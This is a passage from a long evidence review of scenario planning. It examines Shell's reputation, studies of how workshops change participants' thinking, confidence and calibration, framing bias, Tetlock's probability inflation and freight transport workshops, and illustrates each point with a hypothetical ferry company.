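Fosbrook calls a direct link between the scenarios and Shell's improved strategy or finances "questionable", and argues that business publishing did much to create the legend. The journalist Art Kleiner wrote an influential account of Wack in 1989, then ghostwrote well-known books by two former Shell planners, Peter Schwartz and Arie de Geus. Readers who find the same story in all three might mistake it for independent confirmation. Kleiner conceded in strategy+business that most companies that write scenarios, including Shell, struggle to base decisions on them.

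The company's own people supply most of the remaining evidence. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte, 2005) repeats Wack's criticism of forecasting, and two of the three writers worked for Shell at the time. Former members of the scenario team also donated the main public archive. Even basic dates are uncertain. Turnbull places a retreat at a French monastery before the September 1972 presentation and says the planners learned there that the crisis scenario interested executives most. Fosbrook dates the retreat to May 1974. Unless there were two retreats, one of these dates is wrong. If Fosbrook is right, the retreat could not have influenced anything Shell did before the embargo.

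Turnbull thinks Fosbrook goes too far, because Wack's papers show that the forecasts did influence Shell. He cites its decision to warn governments, and he seems to be right about that. But Shell could have warned governments without changing what it built.

### How much credit do the scenarios deserve?

A defender of the scenarios can argue that Wack's team got the most important thing right, because it explained to top management why exporters would hold back oil a year before they did. Managers in dozens of countries then had a shared picture of the crisis when it came, which could have saved months of argument. Those months could be worth a great deal in an industry that commits money for decades. The scenarios may also have kept managers from proposing bad projects, which nobody would have recorded.

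It is plausible that scenarios helped Shell succeed, but Wilkinson and Kupers, who are sympathetic to the method and had unusual access to those involved, found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies. They think that scenarios written for a particular project or country did lead to better decisions, and that the famous global ones helped "only indirectly". The scenarios seem to deserve some credit for helping Shell understand the 1973 oil crisis faster, but the evidence doesn't support crediting them with Shell's position in the industry.

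Shell's history shows that scenarios can influence decision makers. Top management changed how the company planned after seeing them, and Shell invested heavily in nuclear power partly because of them. But one company's experience isn't enough to estimate how much the method helps on average. Fosbrook mentions that General Electric was experimenting with scenario planning by 1967 and that its market share dropped steeply in the 1980s, but blaming scenarios for that drop would be as wrong as crediting them with Shell's success.

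## Does taking part change how people see their situation?

Participants in scenario exercises often say that they think differently afterwards, and in one study they reported a very large change. Researchers know much less about whether participants understand their situation any better. Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, quote Pierre Wack as saying that scenarios "aim at perceptions inside the heads of decision makers" and that the hoped-for change usually does not happen.

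### How to measure a mental model

Researchers usually measure this with a questionnaire in which participants rate general statements about how they think, before and after the exercise. In 2012 Glick, Chermack and two colleagues used this method to study the style of participants' mental models, meaning the general outlook a person brings to problems. A questionnaire is quick and produces a number, but a ferry manager could honestly report a broader outlook without changing any of her views about ferries.

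A causal map shows more directly what she believes about her own company. She lists the things that affect its results and draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. These are the links she might draw before and after the exercise.

| Link | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A higher diesel price raises running costs | Yes | Yes |
| Higher running costs reduce profit | Yes | Yes |
| More passengers increase profit | Yes | Yes |
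| Higher fares reduce passenger numbers | Yes | Yes |
| A newer ship attracts more passengers | Yes | No |
| A bigger roads budget makes a bridge more likely | No | Yes |
| A bridge reduces passenger numbers | No | Yes |
| Fewer passengers lead the company to raise fares | No | Yes |

She has dropped one link and added three, so four of the eight links have changed, or 50 percent. She has also found a loop in which higher fares drive away passengers and the company then raises fares again. Looking for such loops is part of systems thinking, the habit of asking how the parts of a situation affect one another. Replacing "diesel" with "fuel" would not count as a change, nor would adding "bridge" with no arrow to anything. Someone who doesn't know which map came first should make these judgements.

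People rarely draw the same map twice, even when they have learned nothing. If similar managers changed 40 percent of their links after an ordinary planning meeting, the scenarios could account for only 10 of the 50 percentage points. Maps may also reflect what people have just read or discussed, so a manager who has spent two days discussing a bridge will probably draw one. In *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, Crawford (2021) gave volunteers short business cases in high-threat and low-threat versions. In experiments on creative, causal and evaluative thinking, very small changes in the information could bias how the volunteers thought.

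Researchers can also measure shared understanding by checking whether the managers' maps have more links in common after the exercise. *Do participatory scenario exercises promote systems thinking and build consensus?* describes a simpler approach, in which people at workshops on farming and rural livelihoods in Burkina Faso, Nigeria and Malawi ranked research priorities before and after.

Interviews can reveal reasons that don't appear in maps and rankings. An interviewer might ask each manager what could put the ferry out of business, then repeat the question three months later. But the answers are harder to compare, and an interviewer who also ran the workshop may interpret them too favorably.

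### Did participants become more intuitive?

Thomas Chermack, who directs the Scenario Planning Institute at Colorado State University, has co-written many of the before-and-after studies. In 2008 he and Nimon reported that scenario planning changed people's decision-making style, mainly by making them more intuitive. Bodin and colleagues repeated the test with 170 people from ten American organizations, most of them small or medium-sized. The researchers typically held two or three workshops at each organization and wrote the scenarios. Participants then judged the risk and return of their main decisions under each scenario.

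Participants rated 25 statements about themselves from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before the first session and again at the end of the exercise. Forty-four people who did not take part also answered twice. The table gives the average scores. The effect size is the participants' change divided by the standard deviation.

| Decision-making style | Participants, before and after | Effect size | Comparison group, before and after |
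|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (compares options logically) | 3.78 → 2.71 | 1.31 | 2.97 → 2.96 |
| Intuitive (trusts hunches) | 2.91 → 4.02 | 1.51 | 2.68 → 2.66 |
| Dependent (seeks advice) | 2.85 → 3.57 | 1.03 | 2.89 → 2.96 |
| Avoidant (puts decisions off) | 2.36 → 1.67 | 0.73 | 2.31 → 2.77 |
| Spontaneous (makes snap decisions) | 2.54 → 1.85 | 0.73 | 3.01 → 2.94 |

These changes are very large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average participant described herself after the exercise as less rational than about 90 percent of participants had described themselves before it.

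This may not be good news. The rational score is based on statements about planning important decisions carefully and double-checking sources, and a company would have reason to object to the exercise if its managers really had stopped checking their facts. Bodin and colleagues had predicted the drop because they think the rational style ties people to a single best answer. They explain the rise in intuition by saying that participants get better at making sense of the available information, but the survey didn't test whether participants improved at this or any other skill.

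More likely, participants had learned which answers were expected. The survey is meant to measure habits, and few people change their habits that much over a few workshops. But after several sessions on imagination and the limits of prediction, they could probably tell that the facilitators valued intuition. Bodin and colleagues acknowledge that people may give socially desirable answers and that taking the first survey may influence answers to the second.

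The comparison group can't settle this, because its members attended no workshop and had nobody to please. It was also a poor match. The researchers chose people who were willing to complete both surveys, rather than assigning them at random. The comparison group started 0.81 points lower than the participants on the rational style. Three quarters of its members had worked for their organization for at least six years, against 31 percent of the participants who gave background details. Nearly half had already done a scenario exercise, against 23 percent of those participants. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the participants' fall in rational scores, since they ended below the comparison group. However, the comparison group's avoidant score rose by 0.46 points without any exercise, so scores on this survey can change a fair amount for other reasons.

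The paper also has inconsistencies that weaken confidence in the study. Its title refers to four companies, but the text refers to ten organizations. It lists the lack of a control group as a limitation, yet it reports control group results.

Two other studies from Chermack's circle asked participants about their organization and their conversations. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Perceptions of Learning Organization Characteristics* (Haeffner, Leone and colleagues, 2012) used a questionnaire on seven features of a learning organization, one that keeps adapting as its members learn. Participants rated their organizations higher on six of the seven after scenario planning. The organizations may have improved, or employees may have felt warmly towards an employer that had just asked for their views on its future.

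Veliquette, Coons and colleagues (2012) repeated an earlier study of how participants rated the quality of their conversations, because the original sample was small. A larger sample makes the average rating more precise, but it doesn't remove any bias that all the participants share, such as a tendency to rate conversations generously when the facilitator is nearby.

### Does the change last?

The newest evidence comes from environmental planning in Canada. Chermack and colleagues cite a 2025 study led by Elson Galang for the claim that scenario planning broadens what participants consider important, strengthens their systems thinking and builds trust between them. Galang's project followed participants for longer than the studies of decision-making style did. According to Bennett Lab's *Social outcomes of participatory scenario planning for Canadian social-ecological landscapes*, the researchers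 measured systems thinking, trust, environmental goals and empathy before the workshops, after them and three months later. They also interviewed participants.

Galang, Bennett and colleagues (2025) report the results for empathy in *Co-imagining future scenarios can enhance environmental actors' empathy toward future generations*. In November 2022, 18 people from government, research, farming and conservation spent two days in Halifax discussing the wetlands and farmland around the Bay of Fundy. They shared memories of the bay, heard research findings, discussed what would shape its future and made up four stories set in 2072. They also rated how strongly they felt emotions such as compassion towards the bay's plants and animals, the people who depend on it now and those who will in future.

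Empathy for future people and for plants and animals rose a lot during the workshop, while empathy for people alive today did not change significantly. At a similar workshop in Quebec, only empathy for future people rose significantly, though just nine of the 21 participants gave usable answers both times. These uneven results are some evidence that participants weren't just being polite, because people who only wanted to please would probably have raised all their ratings. But after spending hours imagining 2072, participants could also have guessed which rating was supposed to go up.

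The researchers report that the increase in empathy for future people lasted at least three months in both places. They base this on finding no significant change between the end of the workshop and the follow-up, which only 16 people answered in Nova Scotia. With so few people, the comparison would miss an average decline of half a standard deviation about half the time. Still, earlier research they cite found that only showing people scenarios raised empathy at first but not in the longer term, so helping to write the scenarios may make the increase last longer.

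Galang and colleagues had no comparison group and were evaluating their own workshops. McGill University lists designing and facilitating the workshops as part of Galang's doctoral work. The results may still be right, but participants knew that the people handing out the questionnaires had also planned the two-day workshops.

The missing comparison group is a particular problem for systems thinking, because people's ratings of their own systems thinking can rise after exercises other than scenario planning. In *Investigation of the psychometric properties of the German System Thinking Scale*, 97 people played a game about running a hospital emergency department, and their average self-rating rose from 4.06 to 4.29. A similar game would be a useful comparison for a scenario exercise.

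### Does the organization learn too?

Even if individual managers learn something, they may not pass it on. Balarezo (2015) studied this problem for his doctoral thesis, *Learning Through Scenario Planning*, from inside Novozymes, a Danish biotechnology company that gave him full access for three years. He used a theory in which learning moves from individuals to the whole organization in four steps. At the ferry company, a manager might have a hunch about the bridge, explain it to her colleagues and persuade them to act on it together. The company might then add a yearly check of the government's road plans to its budget process. The learning can stop at any step, for example if she explains the hunch badly or if the chief executive has already promised the board a large ship.

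At Novozymes, Balarezo found psychological and social barriers along this path, but he also found that the company used scenario planning to balance looking for new business with running its existing business. He criticizes other writers for claiming that scenario planning improves organizational learning without explaining how the learning overcomes such barriers. He also doubts that one-off workshops have lasting effects, because research on organizational change suggests that people tend to return to their old habits.

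Balarezo's three years of observation could show what happened to ideas after the workshop, which a questionnaire on the last afternoon can't. However, Balarezo studied only one company, which helped pay for the research because it wanted to improve its scenario process. ASSAR, a research project on adapting to climate change in dry regions, had broadly similar results in Mali. Its evaluation found signs of change in individual participants but limited evidence that they had changed as a group. ASSAR recommends follow-up activities with a wide range of people.

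### Is the new picture more accurate?

None of these studies seems to have checked participants' new beliefs against the facts. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* summarizes an argument by Barr and others that managers' mental models may be incomplete or inaccurate and often don't change in time. This is a good reason for managers to reconsider their beliefs, but the new beliefs can be wrong too.

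Suppose the exercise convinces the ferry managers that the state will soon subsidize battery ships, when it has no such plan. Their causal maps would change and become more alike. They might also trust one another more and rate their company higher on learning. The exercise would look like a success on every measure used in these studies, even though the managers would understand their situation less well than before.

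Many of the links in a causal map concern the present or the past, so researchers can check them now, unlike beliefs about 2040. The ferry company's ticket records would give some idea of how many passengers it lost after earlier fare increases. To test beliefs about the effect of a bridge, researchers could ask the managers to estimate how many ferry passengers each of ten other islands lost in the first year after its bridge opened. The managers and a comparison group would both answer before and after the scenario exercise, without seeing the true figures. If the managers' estimates improved more than the comparison group's, the managers would have learned something about the effect of bridges.

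Researchers could also invent a company and decide what drives its profits, so that they know the correct causal map. They could then randomly assign people to study the company with or without scenarios and count the true and false links in each person's map. They would need to count both because someone who links every factor to every other will include all the true links.

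## Does it reduce overconfidence and other errors of judgement?

A scenario exercise could help managers without teaching them anything new if it reduced their unjustified confidence. *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) examined sales forecasts collected from more than 6,000 American firms over five years. The forecasts were biased and too precise, particularly at smaller firms, even though the firms had an incentive to be accurate. Experiments on whether scenarios correct this kind of error have produced conflicting results, and in some of them people's judgement got worse.

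### How to score a person's confidence

A researcher could test a ferry manager's confidence by asking her to estimate next year's passenger numbers on each of 20 routes, giving a range she is 90 percent sure contains the true figure. If she is well calibrated (as accurate as she is confident), about 18 of the true figures will fall inside her ranges. If only 12 do, she is probably overconfident. If all 20 do, she may be underconfident, but a perfectly calibrated manager would also get all 20 about 12 percent of the time, so the researcher would need to ask about more routes to tell.

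Counting hits isn't enough, because with 18 absurdly wide ranges and two that are obviously wrong she would hit exactly 90 percent and tell the company nothing. A better score charges her for width as well as for misses. For 90 percent ranges, a standard penalty is

penalty = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the true value falls outside it

If she gives a range of 380,000 to 420,000 passengers and the true figure falls inside it, her penalty is the width of the range, 40,000. If 425,000 people turn up, 5,000 above the range, her penalty is 40,000 + 20 × 5,000 = 140,000. The 20 is 2 divided by the 10 percent of cases she is supposed to miss, and it means that honest 90 percent ranges give her the lowest penalty in the long run.

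Suppose her best guesses are right on average, and her errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10,000 passengers. The table shows how she would do with ranges of different widths.

| Range around her best guess | How often it contains the true figure | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ±7,000 | 52% | 71,000 |
| ±16,500 | 90% | 41,000 |
| ±25,000 | 99% | 51,000 |
| ±40,000 | almost always | 80,000 |

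If a scenario exercise led her to widen her range from ±7,000 to ±16,500, her judgement would be much better. If it led her to widen it from ±16,500 to ±40,000, she would score worse than someone whose ranges miss half the time. So a researcher who reports only that people widened their ranges hasn't shown that their judgement improved, though it probably did if their ranges started out as narrow as most people's.

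Whether scenarios should help depends on why people's ranges are too narrow. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand forecasts*, describe two explanations from earlier research. People may start from their best guess and not move far enough away from it, or they may be unable to think of reasons the true value would fall outside their range. Scenarios can help with the second problem by supplying those reasons. It is less clear why they would help people move further from their best guess, and a facilitator who begins by asking for one may make this problem worse.

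### Why did two early experiments disagree?

In 1993 Schoemaker published two experiments on how scenarios affect confidence ranges. According to Phadnis and colleagues, MBA students picked strategic issues and gave ranges around their forecasts of figures such as profit margin and market share. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios.

Three years later, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, reported an apparently opposite result. They had 186 people read one scenario, two scenarios or none about how some quantity might change, then forecast it over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. People who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read only one, although advocates of the method would expect the conflict to lower their confidence.

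| | Schoemaker | Kuhn and Sniezek |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | MBA students | Psychology undergraduates |
| What they forecast | Figures tied to strategic issues they had chosen | Social trends such as Chicago's murder rate and world population |
| Comparison | The same students before the scenarios | People who read no scenario |
| Result | Wider ranges, so less confidence | Higher confidence ratings |

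Phadnis and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the discrepancy. One is that only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group. Without one, we can't tell whether Schoemaker's students would have widened their ranges anyway when asked a second time, perhaps because they guessed the question's purpose. The other is that the MBA students knew something about the issues they were dealing with, whereas few psychology undergraduates have firm views on murders in Chicago. People who read a page on a subject they knew nothing about have some reason to feel better informed.

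The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. A confidence rating measures how sure a person is of her forecast, while a range shows which outcomes she thinks possible. Kuhn and Sniezek deliberately separated the two, and found that confidence rose whatever people read, but that the number and type of scenarios affected their subjective uncertainty. So a manager could finish a workshop surer of her forecast while also allowing for a wider range of outcomes. If so, her confidence is a poor guide to whether the workshop helped, and researchers should look at her ranges.

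Neither result shows that anyone became better or worse calibrated. Kuhn and Sniezek's forecasts run until the 2040s, so they cannot all be scored yet. Later work has not settled the question. When Phadnis and colleagues ran scenario workshops with transport experts, average confidence did not change. In 2023, Derbyshire and colleagues wrote that they had run three more controlled experiments related to scenario planning and would report the findings in two further papers.

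### What do forecasters do with a best case and a worst case?

Other researchers have given people a sales history along with optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, then asked for a forecast. These forecasts are short-term, so their accuracy is easier to check. According to Goodwin and colleagues' summary of these studies, Schnaars and Topol found in 1987 that optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. In 2013 Önkal and others also found that scenarios raised confidence when people gave their forecasts as ranges.

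Goodwin and colleagues then ran an experiment with 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey. They told the students they were forecasting demand for six phones and tablets, but had actually generated each product's 20-week history by adding random noise to a constant 125 units. The best forecast for week 21 was therefore always 125. The researchers randomly assigned each student to see only the history, the history with a mildly worded pair of scenarios, or the history with a strongly worded pair. For each product, one scenario gave a reason for higher demand, such as favourable reviews, and the other gave a reason for lower demand, such as a dispute with a supplier.

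Students without scenarios missed the right answer by 16.9 units on average. Those with mild scenarios missed by 24.3 and those with strong ones by 23.4. A standard forecasting program, using the same 20 numbers, missed by 10.7.

The scenarios also had no significant effect on the students' overconfidence. Each student estimated the chance that demand would fall within 5 percent of their forecast, and the researchers used this to calculate how much variation the student expected. The answers implied a standard deviation of roughly 5 or 6 units in every group, for both steady and erratic products. The true figure was 12.5 for three products and 25 for the other three. Even a student who always forecast 125 would have been within 5 percent only 38 percent of the time for the steadier products and 20 percent for the rest, but the no-scenario group's answers implied a chance of around 75 to 80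 percent.

Two opposite scenarios may have made forecasts worse by strengthening people's existing tendency to give too much weight to the latest figure in a series. For the steadier products, a final week that was 10 units above average raised the typical forecast by about 11 units when students had no scenarios and by about 15 when they had them. Goodwin and colleagues infer that students whose last figure was high focused on the optimistic scenario and dismissed the pessimistic one, while those whose last figure was low did the reverse. The scenarios would then have given both groups a reason to believe in a movement that was only noise. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't observe what students paid attention to.

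The scenario groups also made worse production plans. Students had to divide a capacity of 750 units among the six products. The plans of those without scenarios would have sold 665 units on average, against 628 and 643 in the two scenario groups. The difference between the groups was no longer significant when the researchers recalculated the plans with the program's forecasts in place of the students' and adjusted each plan to use all 750 units. Most students in every group had left some capacity unused, but the groups did not differ significantly in this, so the worse forecasts probably explain the worse plans.

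This experiment arguably had little to do with scenario planning. The students worked alone and read two paragraphs about next week's sales instead of building several stories about the next fifteen years. The researchers also designed the task so that the stories contained no information. If a real supplier were threatening to stop deliveries, a manager who ignored the threat and relied on the 20-week average would be making a mistake. The experiment is still a useful warning, because managers in a workshop can't always tell which of their stories contain information and which are merely interesting. Other research also suggests that people don't weigh opposing scenarios evenly. Goodwin and colleagues cite Newby-Clark and others (2000), who found that people predicting when they would finish a task concentrated on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones.

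Seeing opposing scenarios can also distort people's forecasts. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting when assessing the implications of worst and best case scenarios* (2019), Goodwin and several colleagues asked people to forecast product demand and a stock market index, assuming a particular scenario came true. A forecast for the best case shouldn't depend on whether the forecaster has also read about the worst case, but people who had seen both made more extreme forecasts for each and were more confident in them.

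A manager who uses her worst-case and best-case forecasts as the ends of her range would therefore get a wider range simply because the two scenarios were presented side by side. If her range had been too narrow, this would improve her calibration, but it would not mean that she understood the uncertainty better.

### Does it reduce framing bias?

The most favourable experiment concerns a different error, framing bias. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced this bias and had a better effect on decision quality than traditional strategic planning tools.

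In a typical framing task, participants choose between two plans for a ferry company with 60 jobs at risk. Half read that Plan A will save 20 jobs for certain, while Plan B has a one-in-three chance of saving all 60 and a two-in-three chance of saving none. The other half read that under Plan A 40 people will lose their jobs, while Plan B has a one-in-three chance that nobody will and a two-in-three chance that all 60 will. The plans are identical in both versions, but people tend to prefer the certain option when they read about jobs saved and the gamble when they read about jobs lost. If 70 percent chose Plan A in the first version and 40 percent in the second, the framing gap would be 30 percentage points.

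Scenario planning could plausibly make people's choices depend less on wording, because someone who has worked through what happens to the company under each plan is more likely to notice that saving 20 of 60 jobs means losing 40. Participants would also find it hard to fake a smaller gap in choices between the two versions out of politeness, since each sees only one version and doesn't know what the others chose. But a smaller gap shows only that people became more consistent. If everyone chose the gamble in both versions, the gap would be zero even if the gamble was unwise.

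The finding about decision quality is much weaker because, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated their own decisions. Such ratings can be very misleading. In the production experiment, students who received scenarios gave them average ratings of 4.38 and 4.25 out of 5 for usefulness in constructing forecasts, but their forecasts were about 40 percent less accurate than those of students who had no scenarios.

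Meissner and Wulf compared scenarios with traditional tools, which is better than comparing them with doing nothing because it rules out the possibility that any structured planning would have produced the same ratings. But the students may have given scenarios higher ratings because they found them more enjoyable or more impressive than the tools they already knew from class. An independent panel that judged the decisions without knowing which method each student had used would remove most of this problem.

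### When every outcome starts to look likely

The evidence most damaging to the method comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' political predictions. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked experts to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up, or in which Japan's economy might develop, and to judge how likely the outcomes were. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise, as they must when exactly one of the outcomes has to happen. Afterward, every outcome seemed more likely to them, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent.

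The ferry company's managers could easily make the same mistake. One of them considers three possibilities for the next fifteen years, exactly one of which will come true.

| Outcome | Before the stories | After the stories | After, scaled to total 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bridge | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| The state builds a bridge | 15% | 35% | 27% |
| A private company builds a toll bridge | 5% | 25% | 19% |
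| Total | 100% | 130% | 100% |

To see why a total of 130 percent is a mistake, suppose someone can buy three tickets, one for each outcome, and the ticket for the outcome that occurs pays 100 euros. If she thinks a state bridge has a 35 percent chance, 35 euros is a fair price for that ticket. She would likewise pay 70 and 25 euros for the others, or 130 euros in all. She gets back 100 euros whichever outcome occurs, so she is certain to lose 30.

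Scaling the numbers down removes the contradiction, but her probability of some kind of bridge has still risen from 20 percent to 46 percent, although she has learned nothing about roads, budgets or the ministry. In the earlier choice between the large battery ship and the small ship, the ship with the higher average profit changes at a bridge probability of about 21 percent. If she chose on average profit alone, a morning spent imagining scenarios would have changed which ship she ordered.

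Tetlock thinks this happens because detail makes an outcome feel real. An expert starts with an abstract idea, such as a Canadian break-up, and fills in which province leaves first and what Alberta does next. With each vivid step it becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". But each added detail makes a story less likely, because more things have to happen for it to come true. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts.

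Schoemaker had already suggested that scenario planning works by exploiting this fallacy. If people are overconfident because they dismiss unfamiliar outcomes, a detailed story will counteract that bias by making such outcomes feel more likely than they should. But nothing prevents the story from raising their estimates too far. It would usefully correct someone who had given an outcome no chance at all, but would introduce error for someone who had already thought carefully and arrived at 20 percent.

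Tetlock found that scenario exercises most affected experts with good habits of mind. He divides experts into hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big theory, and foxes, who are more open-minded and draw on many ideas. Foxes normally forecast better. According to Collins, when events surprised the foxes in *Expert Political Judgment*, they revised their beliefs by about 59 percent of the amount that probability theory requires, against 19 percent for hedgehogs. But in the scenario exercises, foxes working on their own specialist subject inflated their probabilities most. They knew enough to think of many plausible paths and were willing to take each one seriously, while hedgehogs dismissed the odd ones. A company would probably choose open-minded specialists for a scenario workshop, and they are the people most at risk of this error.

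Tetlock also found that the exercise made experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence than the totals, since it depends on how two cases turned out, while a total of 158 percent is wrong whatever happens. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point. If a few tens of thousands of them had voted the other way, experts who took a Canadian break-up seriously might have looked farsighted.

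Planners in the intuitive-logics tradition don't ask for probabilities, but that only hides the problem. Managers who order a different ship because a bridge now feels likely have still changed their probabilities, and unless someone writes these down, nobody can notice that they add up to 130 percent.

### When do scenarios help?

The best evidence that scenarios can improve accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored from 2011. Tetlock helped run one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project. The project randomly assigned volunteers to a course of about 45 minutes in scenario thinking, a course of the same length in probability, or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Over the following months, the volunteers predicted events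 such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

The researchers scored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a person gave and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. If no bridge appeared, the manager in the example above would score 0.065 with her original probabilities and 0.32 with her later, scaled-down ones. If the state did build a bridge, she would score 1.37 with the original ones and 0.86 with the later ones. The stories would have helped her if she had been underestimating the chance of a bridge and hurt her if she hadn't, so researchers need many questions to tell whether a method works.

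In the first year, with 85 questions, volunteers with scenario training were significantly more accurate than those with no training, and those with probability training were significantly more accurate still. The differences were modest. Among people working alone, average scores in a question's first week were 0.44 without training, 0.41 after scenario training and 0.40 after probability training, where lower is better. The benefit wasn't consistent, since people working in teams scored 0.22 in the final week without training and 0.24 after scenario training. All three groups were overconfident, the untrained group most of all. The researchers dropped scenario training in the second year and kept probability training.

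Scenarios had misled Tetlock's experts but helped here, likely because the course warned people about the errors those experts had made. It taught them to imagine more possible futures, but also not to overpredict change or let probabilities total more than 100 percent. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, adds that it had them examine assumptions, identify drivers and consider best and worst cases, which is close to what happens in a workshop. The volunteers also saw their scores, so they could find out when they had given an imagined future too much weight. Every volunteer on the course got both the scenarios and the warnings, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

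The tournament tested individual training on questions that stayed open for about three months on average, so it isn't direct evidence about a management team planning fifteen years ahead. The volunteers also weren't typical decision makers. Friedman (2025) notes that the project's forecasts tended to be overconfident, but that it is hard to know how far this applies to national security officials, who rarely make explicit estimates of uncertainty. The same is true of executives, who may have more to gain from scenarios if they are more overconfident than the volunteers were.

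Together, the experiments suggest that scenarios improve calibration when people's ranges are too narrow because they have overlooked a realistic possibility. They make it worse when people have already considered the main possibilities, or when the scenarios add vivid detail but no information. One group of managers can include both kinds of people, so the same exercise might improve some managers' judgement and worsen that of others.

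Schirrmeister, Göhring and Warnke (2020) point out in *Psychological biases and heuristics in the context of foresight and scenario processes* that a bias may be useful or harmful depending on when it operates, and recommend that facilitators adapt the method accordingly. A vivid story, for example, helps the ferry managers take an unfamiliar future seriously, but can mislead them when they judge how likely that future is. They could therefore write down their probabilities privately before the exercise and again a day later, and check that each set adds up to 100 percent. Anyone whose estimate of a bridge had doubled would have to name a fact that justified the change. The managers could also find out how many comparable islands got a bridge within fifteen years of somebody proposing one, the kind of check taught in the tournament's probability course.

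Training can also reduce overconfidence directly. Martin and Mandel (2025) note that some methods work, though they usually require intensive sessions with experienced facilitators, and they tested a version based on automatic feedback that could reach more people. The tournament's probability course took only 45 minutes, and people who took it forecast more accurately than those who took the scenario course. A company that mainly wants better calibrated managers should probably start with this kind of training, and use scenarios to look for possibilities that its managers have missed.

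## Does it change what people choose?

A scenario exercise might change what managers choose without making them better calibrated. Phadnis and colleagues found something similar when they asked American transport experts to judge real investments before and after scenario workshops. Most of the judgements changed, but average confidence barely did. However, managers may change their choices without making them more flexible, and even more flexible choices may not be better.

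### Three workshops on roads, railways and ports

The three one-day workshops were part of Future Freight Flows, a project to help American agencies decide where to invest in freight transport over the next thirty years. They were held at the Washington State Department of Transportation, an ocean port and the US Department of Transportation. The hosts chose what to assess and invited the experts, who included owners of freight companies, transport executives at large firms and government planners. The experts knew the agency would use their judgements in its planning, which makes the task far more realistic than asking students about murders in Chicago. They also hadn't volunteered out of enthusiasm for scenarios.

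The first two workshops followed the same steps. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were in that advice. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping the mix of shippers, carriers and planners similar across scenarios. The experts read a 12-page brochure about their scenario, watched a fictional newscast from November 2037 and discussed what the region would need in that world. Each then divided 100 points among the investments by how useful they would be in that scenario, vetoed one to three as wasteful, and answered the original questions again. After lunch, the groups presented their results to one another and discussed which investments were robust across the scenarios. The experts then answered the questions a third time.

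The table compares the first answers with the last. A judgement counts as changed if the expert switched between yes and no or reported a different level of confidence.

| | Washington State | Ocean port |
|---|---|---|
| Investments assessed | 16 | 15 |
| Judgements compared | 343 | 285 |
| Judgements that changed | 189 (55.1%) | 198 (69.5%) |
| Confidence before | 158 judgements at the highest level | 0.811 on average |
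| Confidence after | 157 judgements at the highest level | 0.814 on average |

(At the port, 0.5 meant a toss-up and 1 meant certainty.)

Although the totals stayed steady, Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016), in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, report that confidence changed in 161 of the Washington judgements. It fell from the highest level in 51 cases and rose to that level in 50. Five experts, for example, had been highly certain that the state should invest in cargo airports in western Washington, but all five became less sure or changed their minds. Six others became highly certain about investing in waterways along the Columbia and Snake rivers.

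In earlier experiments, scenarios had either lowered or raised people's confidence, but in these workshops they did neither on average. A good exercise might well have this effect, since managers should become less sure of some investments and surer of others. But an exercise that moved people's confidence in the wrong direction every time could equally have produced it. The researchers couldn't check whether anyone's confidence had moved closer to their accuracy, because nobody knows the correct answers about Washington's cargo airports.

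### How much of the change came from the scenarios?

The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's considered opinion. Some of the changes are therefore probably random variation, which appears whenever people answer the same question twice. More judgements may have changed at the port because its questionnaire had seven levels of confidence, against Washington's four, and a finer scale records smaller changes. The 69.5 percent is an upper limit on the share of judgements the workshop changed, and the true share could be much lower.

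In Washington, the share of judgements in favour of investing fell from 80 to 73 percent. The scenarios may have caused this by exposing weak projects, but the workshop also made every expert allocate a limited number of points and veto at least one investment. An ordinary meeting about priorities might have made them just as selective.

Some experts may also have dropped out before the end. At the port, the researchers had 404 judgements to compare after the experts had used one scenario, but only 285 after they had seen all the scenarios. If the experts who found the day useless skipped the last questionnaire, the remaining answers would make the workshop look more influential than it was.

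The best evidence that the scenarios themselves mattered comes from the morning, when experts were randomly assigned different scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues used each group's points and vetoes to label investments as useful or wasteful. At the port, an investment was useful in a scenario if it received at least a fifteenth of the points and its share of the points was at least three times its share of the vetoes. The rule for wasteful investments was the reverse. The researchers then checked the direction of the 288 changed judgements.

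| The group's verdict on the investment | Changed judgements | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful in its scenario | 62 | 39 (63%) | 23 (37%) |
| Wasteful in its scenario | 70 | 22 (31%) | 48 (69%) |
| Neither | 156 | 75 (48%) | 81 (52%) |

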